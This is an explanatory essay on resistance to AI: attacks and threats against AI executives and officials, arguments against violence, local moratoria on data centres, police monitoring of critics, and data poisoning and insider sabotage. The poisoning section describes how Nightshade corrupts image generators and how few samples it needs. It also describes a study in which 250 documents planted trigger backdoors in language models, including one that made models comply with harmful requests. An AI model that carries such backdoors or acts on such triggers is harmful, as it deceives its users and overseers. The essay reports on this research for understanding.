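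That history matters because a handful of incidents can't show a trend. Most frightening technologies never provoke a terrorist movement, and the movements that do form usually have an organisation or at least a shared literature on what to attack and why. The suspects in anti-AI violence have been isolated individuals with different complaints. It would be more worrying if later attackers began to cite earlier ones, as Moreno-Gama allegedly hoped when he asked others to join him.

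### Would a belief in extinction justify violence?

Most moral traditions allow people to use force against someone who is about to kill innocent people, if nothing else will stop it. A person who believes that AI companies are about to kill everyone, and that no government will stop them, may think this permission applies. The number of lives at stake seems to strengthen the case. By this reasoning, an act that lowered the chance of eight billion people dying by only one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, far more than the number it killed.

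This argument is somewhat persuasive because its moral premise is a common one. People who accept a high probability of extinction can't answer it just by saying that violence is always wrong, unless they are pacifists. But there are good answers that hold even if the danger is large.

The most practical objection is that an attack would not work. Other laboratories would carry on after the death of one executive, and a successor might be more or less cautious. An attack also gives laboratories a reason to become more secretive and governments a reason to protect them, which makes outside scrutiny harder. No evidence supports the one-in-a-million figure, and an attack could easily raise the risk. If it raised the risk by that amount, the same multiplication would give thousands of additional expected deaths.

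Violence would also damage the cause, because slowing AI by treaty or law requires the cooperation of officials, voters and engineers who are not yet convinced and will not want to be associated with an attempted murder. Veilleux-Lepage worries that governments or companies will use attacks to portray all opposition to AI as extremism, and that people who see lawful criticism treated as a threat will become more radical.

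It is not quite certain that such violence damages the campaign to prevent extinction from AI. After somebody shot dead Brian Thompson, the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024, an Emerson College poll found that 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 thought the killing at least somewhat acceptable. Some people treated Luigi Mangione, who faces charges over it, as a folk hero. But anger at insurers was already common, and the campaign against extinction needs a treaty that includes China, which sympathy among young Americans does not produce.

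The moral objection is even stronger. Experts disagree widely about the probability of extinction, and some of the people building AI believe they are reducing it by staying ahead of less careful developers, though they may be deceiving themselves. A man who decides alone that they deserve to die is acting on his own answer to a question experts have not settled, with nobody to correct him if he is wrong or ill. A firebomb thrown at a house before dawn also endangers anyone asleep inside.

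The permission could not be limited to people who are right, either. In 2020 attackers destroyed about 90 mobile phone masts in Britain, and many of them believed a false story linking 5G signals to Covid-19. They could have made the same self-defence argument. A rule that lets people attack whenever they sincerely expect a catastrophe would permit violence in every such panic, and few of the people it covered would be right.

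### What campaigners and researchers say

The main campaigns against advanced AI reject violence. PauseAI, which wants an international halt to developing the most powerful systems, asks its supporters to protest peacefully and legally. Stop AI, a smaller group in San Francisco, practises nonviolent civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest.

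In November 2025, Stop AI announced that a member had assaulted a colleague and made statements renouncing nonviolence, and that it feared he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. The group told the police and warned the companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. These were the group's allegations, not the findings of a court. The episode suggests that activists may notice a dangerous person before the police do, which is a practical reason not to treat activists as suspects.

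Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that attacks by individuals would not prevent extinction. His *Time* article proposed that governments enforce an international agreement. Critics think an unstable reader may miss the distinction between state enforcement and individual violence. The distinction is still real, because states can announce a rule in advance, apply it to everyone and offer ways of complying, none of which a lone attacker can do.

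### Do warnings or boasts feed the violence?

Critics of the AI safety movement argue that predictions of extinction are bound to drive somebody to violence. Veilleux-Lepage's account gives them some support. Safety researchers describe the danger, explain how it would come about, say which companies are responsible and complain that regulation is failing. A would-be attacker needs to add only the beliefs that lawful methods are exhausted and that he must act. Kaczynski also borrowed from respectable writers, but their books were fairly obscure, whereas today's warnings appear in Senate testimony and in the AI companies' own publications.

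At the July panel, though, Veilleux-Lepage blamed the industry's "AI evangelism", its habit of announcing that the technology will change everything and that nobody can stop it. He said executives who talk like this inflame the grievances of people who already feel they have no recourse. Both he and Lubrano cautioned against equating calls for regulation or organised opposition to data centres with extremism, and Lubrano thought listening to such concerns could reduce extremism.

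Some of the people who warn that AI could cause human extinction are also building it. In 2023 Altman and the heads of other leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They then went on building more powerful systems. A frightened reader could therefore learn from the industry's own leaders, and not only from obscure forums, that AI might kill everyone.

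The alleged writings in the San Francisco case are about extinction, not unemployment, so the accused probably took the content of his fears from warnings about AI. That does not show that the warnings caused the attack. Millions of people have read the same warnings and done no more than sign a petition, and his lawyers say he was psychotic.

Messages like "nobody can stop this technology" and "we are certainly doomed" make ordinary politics look hopeless, whether they come from a salesman or a critic. A warning that also explains what voters and governments could still do gives a frightened person an alternative to violence. It would be a mistake to ask researchers to keep quiet about a danger they believe in. If they are right, silence could lead to far more deaths than any lone attacker could cause, and hiding the danger would give people a good reason to distrust everyone in charge.

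### Moral stigma as a peaceful alternative

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that opponents might slow AI by making it shameful to build, without laws or bombs. He presented this as a forecast and took no position on whether it would be good. He wrote that people tend to treat harmful activities as evil, and that if enough of them lose their jobs to AI or find its uses disgusting or frightening, they may come to see AI researchers as they now see arms dealers.

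Stigma would deprive AI research of people, money and services. Talented people would leave for fields of computing that did not embarrass their families. Investors would avoid AI as some already avoid tobacco and weapons, and law firms, banks and suppliers would follow to protect their reputations. Miller thinks AI researchers would be especially easy to shame because they are used to being admired, and most could find well-paid work elsewhere. Legislation would then be easier to pass. He points out that revulsion at gas in the First World War came before the international ban on chemical weapons, and that human cloning became taboo in the 1990s before many governments prohibited it.

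He rules out violence on tactical grounds, because it destroys the moral superiority on which the strategy depends. Even a would-be attacker should accept this argument if he wants AI researchers to look wicked, because trying to murder one makes them look like victims.

The precedents are less encouraging than Miller suggests. Few people's incomes depended on human cloning, and armies had other weapons when they gave up gas. AI already has paying customers and many users, and investors expect to make fortunes from it. A taboo that took hold only in the West might move the research elsewhere, which is why Miller thinks it would need to reach China too. Stigma can also fade, as his example of cannabis shows.

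Stigma can be harsher than the word "peaceful" implies. Miller imagines parents disowning their children, landlords refusing to rent to researchers, and bodyguards and police finding them too disgusting to protect. None of that is violence, but losing protection would make researchers easier to attack. If the public compared them with mass murderers, unstable people would also hear roughly what Kaczynski told himself. Campaigners can avoid much of this by condemning the work and leaving the workers an honourable way out. The animal-rights movement also offered its targets a way out, but some of its members still sent letter bombs.

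## Local opposition to data centres, from zoning votes to gunfire

AI companies can train a model without the public's permission, but a data centre needs land, a grid connection and, in most American towns, approval from a council or county board. People who live nearby therefore have a lawful way to stop part of the AI industry, which translators who lose their jobs to AI lack, and they use it often. A few opponents have also broken the law, and in April 2026 somebody fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis councillor's front door.

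### What residents object to

A Gallup survey in March found that 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed (cited in Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). Opponents most often mentioned data centres' use of water and energy. They also worried about quality of life, higher bills and pollution, especially noise.

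Whether the complaint about bills is justified depends on who pays for the grid. A data centre that draws 50 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 40,000 American homes, and the utility may have to build new lines and substations to supply it. Utilities normally recover such costs through the rates all customers pay, so households can end up paying for equipment they don't need. Fortune (2026) quoted a resident, Lorraine McAvoy, who said the cost of improvements "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility". But a data centre that pays its full share can lower other customers' bills by helping to cover the grid's fixed costs. Much of the argument is therefore about whether data centres should have a separate, higher rate.

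Water matters most in dry places. The Colorado town of Lochbuie has passed a five-year ban on AI data centres. Its mayor, Jamie Jeffrey, wrote in *My Town Passed a Data Center Moratorium. Yours Can, Too* (2026) that a single large data centre can use as much water as the whole town, depending on where it is.

Secrecy makes these worries worse. Developers often ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, so residents may first hear of a project when it is close to approval. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argued that technology companies are responsible for informing the communities they build in, and that a moratorium is useful only if officials gather data during it.

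Some opponents object to AI itself, or to the companies that control it. Local Progress' *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, describes the construction boom as a corporate power grab over the economy and daily life. This resembles the fear of being ruled by whoever owns the AI. But the guide's practical advice is about permits, transparency and tax breaks, issues that also matter to people who use chatbots every day but don't want a noisy data centre behind their house.

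### Moratoria, ballots and lawsuits

The most popular tool is the moratorium, a temporary halt on approvals that gives officials time to write rules. Hunter reports that researchers at the University of Virginia had reviewed more than 300 local moratoria in force across 45 states by early November 2026. Their records include 73 passed in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, but only 28 in September. The most common length is a year, and governments have extended at least 25 moratoria.

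Other counts are higher. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) included outright bans, which may explain part of the difference. Readers can check such totals against the dataset in Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation*, which codes 348 moratorium texts clause by clause and whose underlying documents are open to anyone.

Voters have gone further than officials. In June a ballot measure to ban data centres permanently in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, was heading for an easy win, according to *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (Baustin, 2026). On 3 November voters in ten states decided 47 local measures. They approved 33 of the 34 that restricted data centres and rejected all 13 that favoured them, giving those 13 an average of only 20% of the vote. Janesville, Wisconsin, now requires a public vote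 on any project over $450 million at a former car factory, and voters in Perry, Ohio, demanded financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks.

Residents have also voted out officials who supported data centres. In 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member up for election who had backed an Amazon data centre. In 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had supported a data centre, and the new board cancelled the project.

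These channels are not open everywhere. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that a judge in Independence, Missouri, ruled that the law did not allow residents to force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. But opponents in Frederick County, Maryland, submitted 21,029 valid signatures, more than the 15,611 they needed. Developers have also gone to court, and TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reported that they were starting to win.

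### New York's statewide pause

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose its own moratorium. Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, explains that it suspends discretionary state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more. The suspension lasts until officials finish studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

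The moratorium exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research, and any project whose application was complete before 14 July. Projects that need only local permits can also go ahead. The legislature had passed a stricter bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts, which Hochul had not signed when she issued her order. Developers who shrink a project to 49 megawatts may therefore still face restrictions later.

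Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the affected projects at $10 billion. The total planned may be larger, since the grid operator had requests from data centres for nearly 12 gigawatts of power in May. But requests cost much less than construction, and developers may file several before choosing a site.

Maine nearly adopted a moratorium before New York did. Its legislature approved an 18-month pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Similar bills had failed in six other states by 1 July, according to *Pausing Progress?*, an article from ACEC, the engineering industry's trade association.

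Governors have been slow to copy New York. In September Wes Moore of Maryland proposed new rules but no pause (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*). Most later moratoria have been local. President Trump, who wants faster construction, wrote in August that communities opposing data centres would "end up being backwards and poor". On 3 December he signed a law to speed up federal permits, but most data centres don't need one, so local governments keep much of their power to reject projects.

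### How much have they stopped?

Journalists most often quote figures from Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition and sells detailed reports on it. It estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between the end of March and June 2025, more than in all the previous quarters since 2023 combined. Its total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026).

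Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted a record total of at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, while the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833. The total then fell by almost half. The newest figure, from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), is 45 projects worth $68 billion between April and June, which is also less than in the same months of 2025.

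The dollar value of projects affected by opposition can swing widely because a single campus can cost many billions. In 2025, one quarter accounted for over 60% of the year's total. The number of groups, petitions and moratoria is probably a better guide to the strength of the opposition than dollar value.

The dollar values also exaggerate what opponents have prevented. They combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, so a campus that opens six months late can add as much to the total as one that never opens. The headline of Uko (2026), *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*, omits the word "delayed". Most of a project's value is also money that the developer planned to spend but had not yet spent when residents objected. A cancelled project stays in the count even if the developer builds the same thing in the next county.

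It is also hard to know what would have happened without the opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an analysis by the research firm Sightline Climate, which found that up to half of the data centre projects due worldwide in 2026 could be late. The causes included shortages of power and grid equipment as well as local resistance. If a project has no electricity supply, a council's delay may not make it any later.

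SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centres, thinks even the claims of general delay are exaggerated. It says they rest on unfounded announcements of enormous projects and a misunderstanding of how long construction takes. It accepts that some projects have slipped, including ones it had flagged itself, but says others are on time. Both SemiAnalysis and Data Center Watch sell their research, so neither is disinterested.

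Trackers can also undercount the projects that local opposition prevents. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) noted that governments increasingly write restrictions before any developer arrives. If a company looks at a county's rules and never applies, no tracker will record a blocked project. This could be one reason for the drop in spring 2026, though one quarter is not enough to tell.

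### Arrests, threats and gunfire

The angriest disputes have led to disorder. In *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in September that police had arrested residents at public meetings and that local officials were receiving threats. Threatening a councillor's family to frighten the council is very different from refusing to give up the microphone, which may be a minor offence but is still an attempt to persuade.

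The worst known attack in this dispute took place in Indianapolis. Ron Gibson, a member of the City-County Council, said someone fired 13 rounds at his front door shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026. He said the gunfire woke him and his eight-year-old son but hurt neither of them, according to CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times*. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

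Less than a week earlier, Gibson had spoken in favour of a proposed data centre in his district, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member's home*. The timing and the note suggest that the project was the motive, but we can't tell from them whether the shooter was worried about bills, the neighbourhood or AI. WFYI (2026) reported that police believed the shooting was an "isolated, targeted incident" and that the FBI was helping to investigate. Those early reports mentioned no suspect or charges.

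The shooting fits the pattern of target substitution, since a councillor's house is much easier to reach than a technology company's headquarters. It also fits a broader rise in threats against American politicians. ASIS International's *Public Officials Face Violent Threats Like Never Before* discussed the shooting alongside the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, which had nothing to do with data centres. The same dispute over land might have stayed nonviolent in a country with less political hostility.

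The largest confrontation in Europe was a mass trespass at a Microsoft construction site. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reported in November 2026 that Amsterdam police had arrested between 150 and 200 people there. The protesters objected to powering data centres with fossil-fuel generators, and a coalition called Stop Dirty Data Centers demanded a halt to AI data centre expansion.

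According to police, officers first confiscated tools for breaking in and let the protesters go on to demonstrate peacefully. Police said some protesters then entered the site "with violence", and that officers found damage there and allegedly stolen items in protesters' belongings. Police said they made the arrests on suspicion of trespassing, which is far less serious than assault. Most of those arrested may have only walked onto the site, which is ordinary civil disobedience. Anyone who wrecked equipment committed sabotage, but a court would have to establish who did.

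### When police watch the critics

Security agencies had begun to worry about data centres before the shooting in Indianapolis. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports details of a confidential December 2025 bulletin from the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre inside the Philadelphia Police Department. Fusion centres are offices where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence, and they multiplied after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

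The analysts wrote that "domestic violent extremists", from white supremacists to anarchists, were probably interested in attacking AI data centres. They admitted they had no specific information about any such plan in the Philadelphia area. Their evidence included a user who wanted to "burn down" data centres, but also a Facebook meme and references to the revolt against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. Their indicators of risk included "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning speech and protest that the US constitution may well protect.

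This shows how a label such as "anti-tech extremism" can be applied to people it was never meant for. A mayor who wants to save her town's water is neither violent nor against technology. But if police treat disruptive protest as a sign of extremism, a rushed analyst may group the town's residents with an arsonist. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told Sledge and Biddle that the bulletin associated terrorism with "legitimate, popular political concerns".

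The security case for monitoring is still serious, because attackers sometimes announce their intentions and public posts are easy to read. Four months after the bulletin, somebody shot at Gibson's house, and within days a man allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman. In September vandals in Montreal sprayed "burn the data centers" on an AI institute. Officials who had ignored every such phrase online would have had to justify that decision if someone who posted one had later killed a person.

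But the analysts were right only in a general way. They worried about buildings near Philadelphia, and a warning about those would not have protected a councillor in Indianapolis. Angry speech is a poor guide to who is dangerous because so many people are angry. Suppose a million people post furious messages about data centres and ten of them would attack somebody. A screening method that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest would still produce about 10,000 false alarms.

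Critics of monitoring also say it can cause the violence it is meant to prevent, because it strengthens people's belief that they can't object through lawful channels. A resident who learns that police have filed her neighbour's meme under terrorism may stay away from the next hearing. Moderates are likely to leave the movement first, since they have jobs and reputations to protect, and the angriest members will remain.

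This is plausible, but the events of 2026 don't prove it. The Philadelphia bulletin was secret until June, so it can't have provoked the April attacks. Somebody shot at Gibson's house in a year when opponents of data centres were winning almost every vote they could get. Open political channels don't stop everyone from turning to violence, especially in a district where the councillor has just taken the other side.

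The stronger objection to broad monitoring is that it drives away informants. Stop AI reported a dangerous member in 2025, but activists will be less willing to do that if they expect police to treat them as suspects. Police can investigate threats, weapons purchases and people who scout an official's home without keeping files on peaceful protesters. That would give up little security, because knowing that someone likes *Dune* is almost useless for predicting violence.

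### Does it slow AI or move the building?

Most of these campaigners want a particular data centre to be built somewhere else and have no plan to slow AI. Judged by whether the building goes elsewhere, they have been very successful, almost entirely through votes and permitting decisions.

Local opposition has probably had little effect on the most advanced AI so far. The United States has roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, and even the higher count of moratoria covers little more than 1% of them. Many of those places had no project pending when they passed restrictions. Hunter lists Superior, Wisconsin, and Broken Arrow, Oklahoma, among them. Uko reported that investment in data centres was still rising despite the cancellations.

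Frontier AI companies are best able to get around local opposition. They can pay for their own power plants, offer a county more money, or build abroad, including in the Gulf, where Iranian strikes hit data centres in 2026. A smaller company that rents its computers has fewer options and may suffer more from the same moratorium. Opposition could therefore increase the largest firms' share of the industry, contrary to what critics of corporate power want.

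Still, 1% of local governments can matter if they control sites that developers need. A huge data centre needs spare electricity, fast fibre connections and a lot of land, and few places have all three. According to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*, resistance was starting to affect whether the industry can build, as well as where. If power is scarce, losing a site that has it could delay a developer by many months.

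Virginia is the state to watch. It has more data centres than any other, and its legislature held over a moratorium bill instead of rejecting it. In October, protesters in Virginia Beach rallied for a statewide pause. A strict pause there would slow AI more than bans in another hundred towns where nobody has proposed a data centre.

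## Data poisoning by artists and sabotage by insiders

AI companies took much of their training data from people who never agreed to supply it. Illustrators have had much less say over who copies their pictures than towns have over whether a data centre is built. Some artists have responded with data poisoning, altering material that AI models learn from so that the models learn something wrong. Employees of AI companies, and of businesses that buy AI, could do damage more directly.

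### How poisoning works

Developers collect much of their training data with crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. An image generator learns what "dog" means from pictures with "dog" in the caption, and if enough of those pictures are misleading, it will draw dogs badly. Language models learn from text in a similar way, so false statements and faulty code in their training data could make them worse.

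Some poisoners want to make a model worse for everyone. Others want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a request contains a particular word or phrase. A backdoor is a security problem but does little to slow AI development, because the model still works normally for almost everyone.

Planting a false web page for a chatbot to find is easier, but it usually affects the chatbot's search results without changing the model. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quoted a writer who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and found chatbots repeating the story within 24 hours. Training a new model takes far longer, so the chatbots had probably looked the page up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) blamed coordinated misinformation groups for a false DuckDuckGo search summary about Donald Trump dying of rabies,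 which probably also came from web pages found by search.

### Nightshade

In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) described a poisoning tool they built at the University of Chicago for artists, film studios, publishers and other image owners. Until then, owners could only ask crawlers to stay away, by posting a notice on their website or joining an opt-out list. Companies could ignore these requests, and owners had no reliable way to tell if they had. Shan and colleagues wanted to make ignoring them risky, so that companies would negotiate licences instead.

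The tool makes small changes to a picture. For example, it can make a picture of a dog resemble a cat to an image generator. A person still sees a dog, and the caption correctly says "dog", so nothing looks out of place. A model that trains on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when someone asks for dogs. Glaze, an earlier tool, tries only to stop people from imitating one artist's style by training a model on 10 or 20 of that artist's pictures.

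Nightshade needs surprisingly few poisoned pictures, because they compete only with other pictures of the same thing. In a popular collection of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of concepts each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions.

Shan and colleagues tested the tool on four image generators. They trained one from scratch on a million images and updated three existing models with 100,000 new images each. About 100 poisoned images were usually enough to make a model draw a concept wrongly, whereas it took 500 to 1,000 ordinary images with false captions. The damage spread to related words, so a model poisoned on "dog" also drew puppies and huskies wrongly. When the team poisoned 250 concepts in one model, with 100 images for each concept, the model's overall scores fell below those of a system from 2017.

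That attack took 25,000 poisoned pictures (250 times 100), a quarter as many as the clean images in the update. A company that trains on hundreds of millions of images would be much harder to hurt than one that updates an old model with a small batch of new ones. In the model trained from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed stayed at about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. "Dog" appears in roughly 0.1% of captions, so if the 2% ratio held for a collection of 600 million images, corrupting this one word would take at least 12,000 poisoned pictures. Artists could post that many, but they would have to agree on a target.

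People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze together had passed 8.8 million downloads, according to *Light in the darkness* (Paradowski, 2025). These counts show how many people wanted protection, but not how many altered pictures they posted or whether any developer trained on them.

### How well the protection holds up

Shan and colleagues tried several ways of filtering out their own poisoned pictures. Two of the filters caught only about half of them, and removing those barely reduced the damage. But in 2025 *LightShed*, a paper by researchers in Darmstadt, Cambridge and San Antonio, reported a detector that caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. The detector can also undo Nightshade's changes to a picture, so a company can train on it as usual.

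The detector depends on Nightshade being free to download, which lets anyone run it on as many pictures as they like and train a program to recognise its changes. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) found that the changes made by Nightshade and Glaze are subtle to the eye but follow a consistent pattern. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), tested an updated version of Glaze on the work of a cartoonist who had given permission, and found that it protected the work no better than the old version against a determined imitator.

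Artists are at a disadvantage because a picture posted in 2024 keeps its 2024 protection, while a developer can wait for a better detector. Hanna Foerster, who led the work on the detector, told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade are still at risk of having their work used without consent.

Shan and colleagues pointed out that if a company detects poisoned pictures and throws them away, it has still done what the artist originally asked. The artist loses only if the company cleans the pictures and trains on them anyway.

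### The experiment with 250 documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that poisoning a language model takes roughly the same number of malicious samples whatever the model's size. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

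Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on models of every size, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Results were similar with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a later stage of training, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests.

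This finding matters for security, but it doesn't show that 250 documents can ruin a frontier model. The poisoned models wrote normally unless somebody used the trigger, and leading companies' models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that companies do before release. In one of their experiments, more training on clean text gradually weakened it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed, so the near-constant number of documents may not apply to every kind of poisoning.

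The documents also have to get into the training data, and developers filter what their crawlers collect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) modelled how those filters affect text planted on ordinary websites, and argued that poisoning training data this way is feasible.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began around the start of 2026, tries to damage language models in general. It asks website owners to feed AI crawlers bad text and faulty code. In a website statement quoted by Futurism, the campaign endorses the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view of AI as a threat to humanity and adds, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The campaign is motivated by existential risk and targets data instead of people. Because its stated purpose is damage, it counts as attempted sabotage. Nightshade is harder to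 classify because artists use it to alter their own pictures, and it affects only companies that take them.

It is not clear who is behind the campaign. An anonymous source told The Register that its members worked for major US AI companies, and Futurism repeated this, but nobody has publicly confirmed it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, found that one developer ran the service and wrote more than half the posts in its Reddit forum, so it may be largely one person's project. The source also said that nobody could stop the technology and "What's left is weapons", though feeding nonsense to a crawler is far less serious than hurting people.

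Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 samples from the service and checked 322 by hand. About 68% contained errors, such as invented facts or code that did the opposite of what it should. They also ran the code through a public filter that developers can use to clean training data. The filter accepted 93.6% of it, almost the same as for real code (95.0%), because it checks whether code is well formed, not whether it is correct. Filters for ordinary text let through between 0.1% and about half.

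But there is little sign that the poison has reached many models. Common Crawl, a public archive that many AI companies use, stored only 14 pages from Poison Fountain in the first half of 2026, all from the developer's own site. The filter for code normally handles files from public code libraries, so the faulty code would reach the filter only if someone uploaded it to one of them. AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers collect, so those crawlers may have picked up much more. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of the material, so its effect is unknown.

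The 250-document result is little help in predicting that effect, because those documents all taught the same response to the same trigger, while Poison Fountain produces different errors each time. If Poison Fountain did work, it might make AI less reliable before it made AI less powerful, which would poorly serve people who fear losing control of AI. Faulty code written by a poisoned model could also harm ordinary people who use the software.

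### Sabotage from inside

An employee with access to a company's computers could do far more harm than an outsider with a website. Veilleux-Lepage, the terrorism researcher, describes two kinds of people who might. One is a worker who has lost a job or status to automation and who knows the building and its routines. The other is an AI researcher who comes to believe that they have helped to build something catastrophic and that nobody in charge will act. (A rival state might also recruit an insider, but that person's motive could simply be money.)

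Veilleux-Lepage's closest example of the angry worker is a fire in April 2026 at a Kimberly-Clark warehouse in Ontario, California, which caused an estimated $500 million in damage. Prosecutors allege that a logistics contractor's employee started it over low pay. Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that the accused did not mention AI. If the allegation is true, the case shows how much one employee can destroy, but it isn't evidence of resistance to AI.

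Veilleux-Lepage knows of no AI researcher who has committed or planned political violence. He thinks it could happen, because a researcher who expects an irreversible catastrophe soon may think that exposing the work would come too late, and try to stop it directly. Edward Snowden, by contrast, leaked documents about American surveillance in the hope that public knowledge would lead to reform.

This is plausible, but sabotage, like an attack on an executive, would probably fail because other laboratories would carry on. A respected researcher who resigns can also get journalists and legislators to listen, and would lose much of their credibility by secretly committing sabotage.

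The best-known accusation of sabotage inside an AI company has nothing to do with fear of AI. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. It later sued him for about $1.1 million. Chinese media reported that he was unhappy with how the company allocated computing resources. ByteDance said its commercial models were unaffected and that reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated.

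### Refusing, striking and speaking out

Employees who object to AI usually do so openly and have sometimes won. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios may use AI in scripts. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation.

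Strikers withhold their own labour and whistleblowers disclose what they know. Neither act is sabotage, which means damaging other people's work.

Surveys often blur the distinction between refusal and sabotage. In 2025 Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, reported that 31% of employees admitted to sabotaging their employer's AI strategy. But its definition of sabotage included refusing to use AI tools, which a person may do because the tools are bad. A smaller share admitted to tampering with performance figures to make AI look useless, which is much closer to sabotage. Vendors run most of these surveys, and they have an interest in blaming slow adoption on the staff instead of the product.

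Even real sabotage of this sort would mainly slow the use of AI rather than its development. An insurance clerk who ignores a chatbot doesn't delay the next model unless so many workers do the same that businesses stop paying for AI and investors lose interest.

### Has any of this slowed AI?

There is no good evidence that poisoning or insider sabotage has measurably slowed AI development. No major developer is known to have withdrawn or delayed a model because of Nightshade or Poison Fountain. Companies might keep such a problem quiet, but image generators and language models improved quickly while people were using these tools.

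Public data contains few traces of poisoning. Zhang and colleagues also looked for output from Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated pages. They searched more than 443 million documents in a widely used training collection and found only one page of it.

Nightshade could still have helped artists without breaking a model, since its purpose was to make companies pay for licences. Some companies have signed licensing deals, but they were also facing copyright lawsuits, which probably worried them more.

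Withholding data is likely to be a bigger obstacle than poisoning it. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers, according to figures that Zhang and colleagues cite. Between 2023 and 2024, over 28% of the most important and actively maintained sources in one large training collection became fully off limits. Blocking is lawful, and it works against any crawler that obeys the rules or can't get around the barrier. But like the local bans on data centres, it may favour the largest AI companies, which can afford to buy data that smaller ones previously took for free.

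## Attacks on nuclear programmes: what states have done when a rival's technology frightened them

A government with bombers and hackers could do far more to stop an AI project than artists or employees can. No state is known to have attacked a rival's AI laboratories for fear of falling behind. The closest precedent is the nuclear weapons programme, which also takes years and so gives frightened neighbours time to act. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counted more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear sites or materials in states that had no nuclear weapons. Many took place during wars that had started for other reasons.

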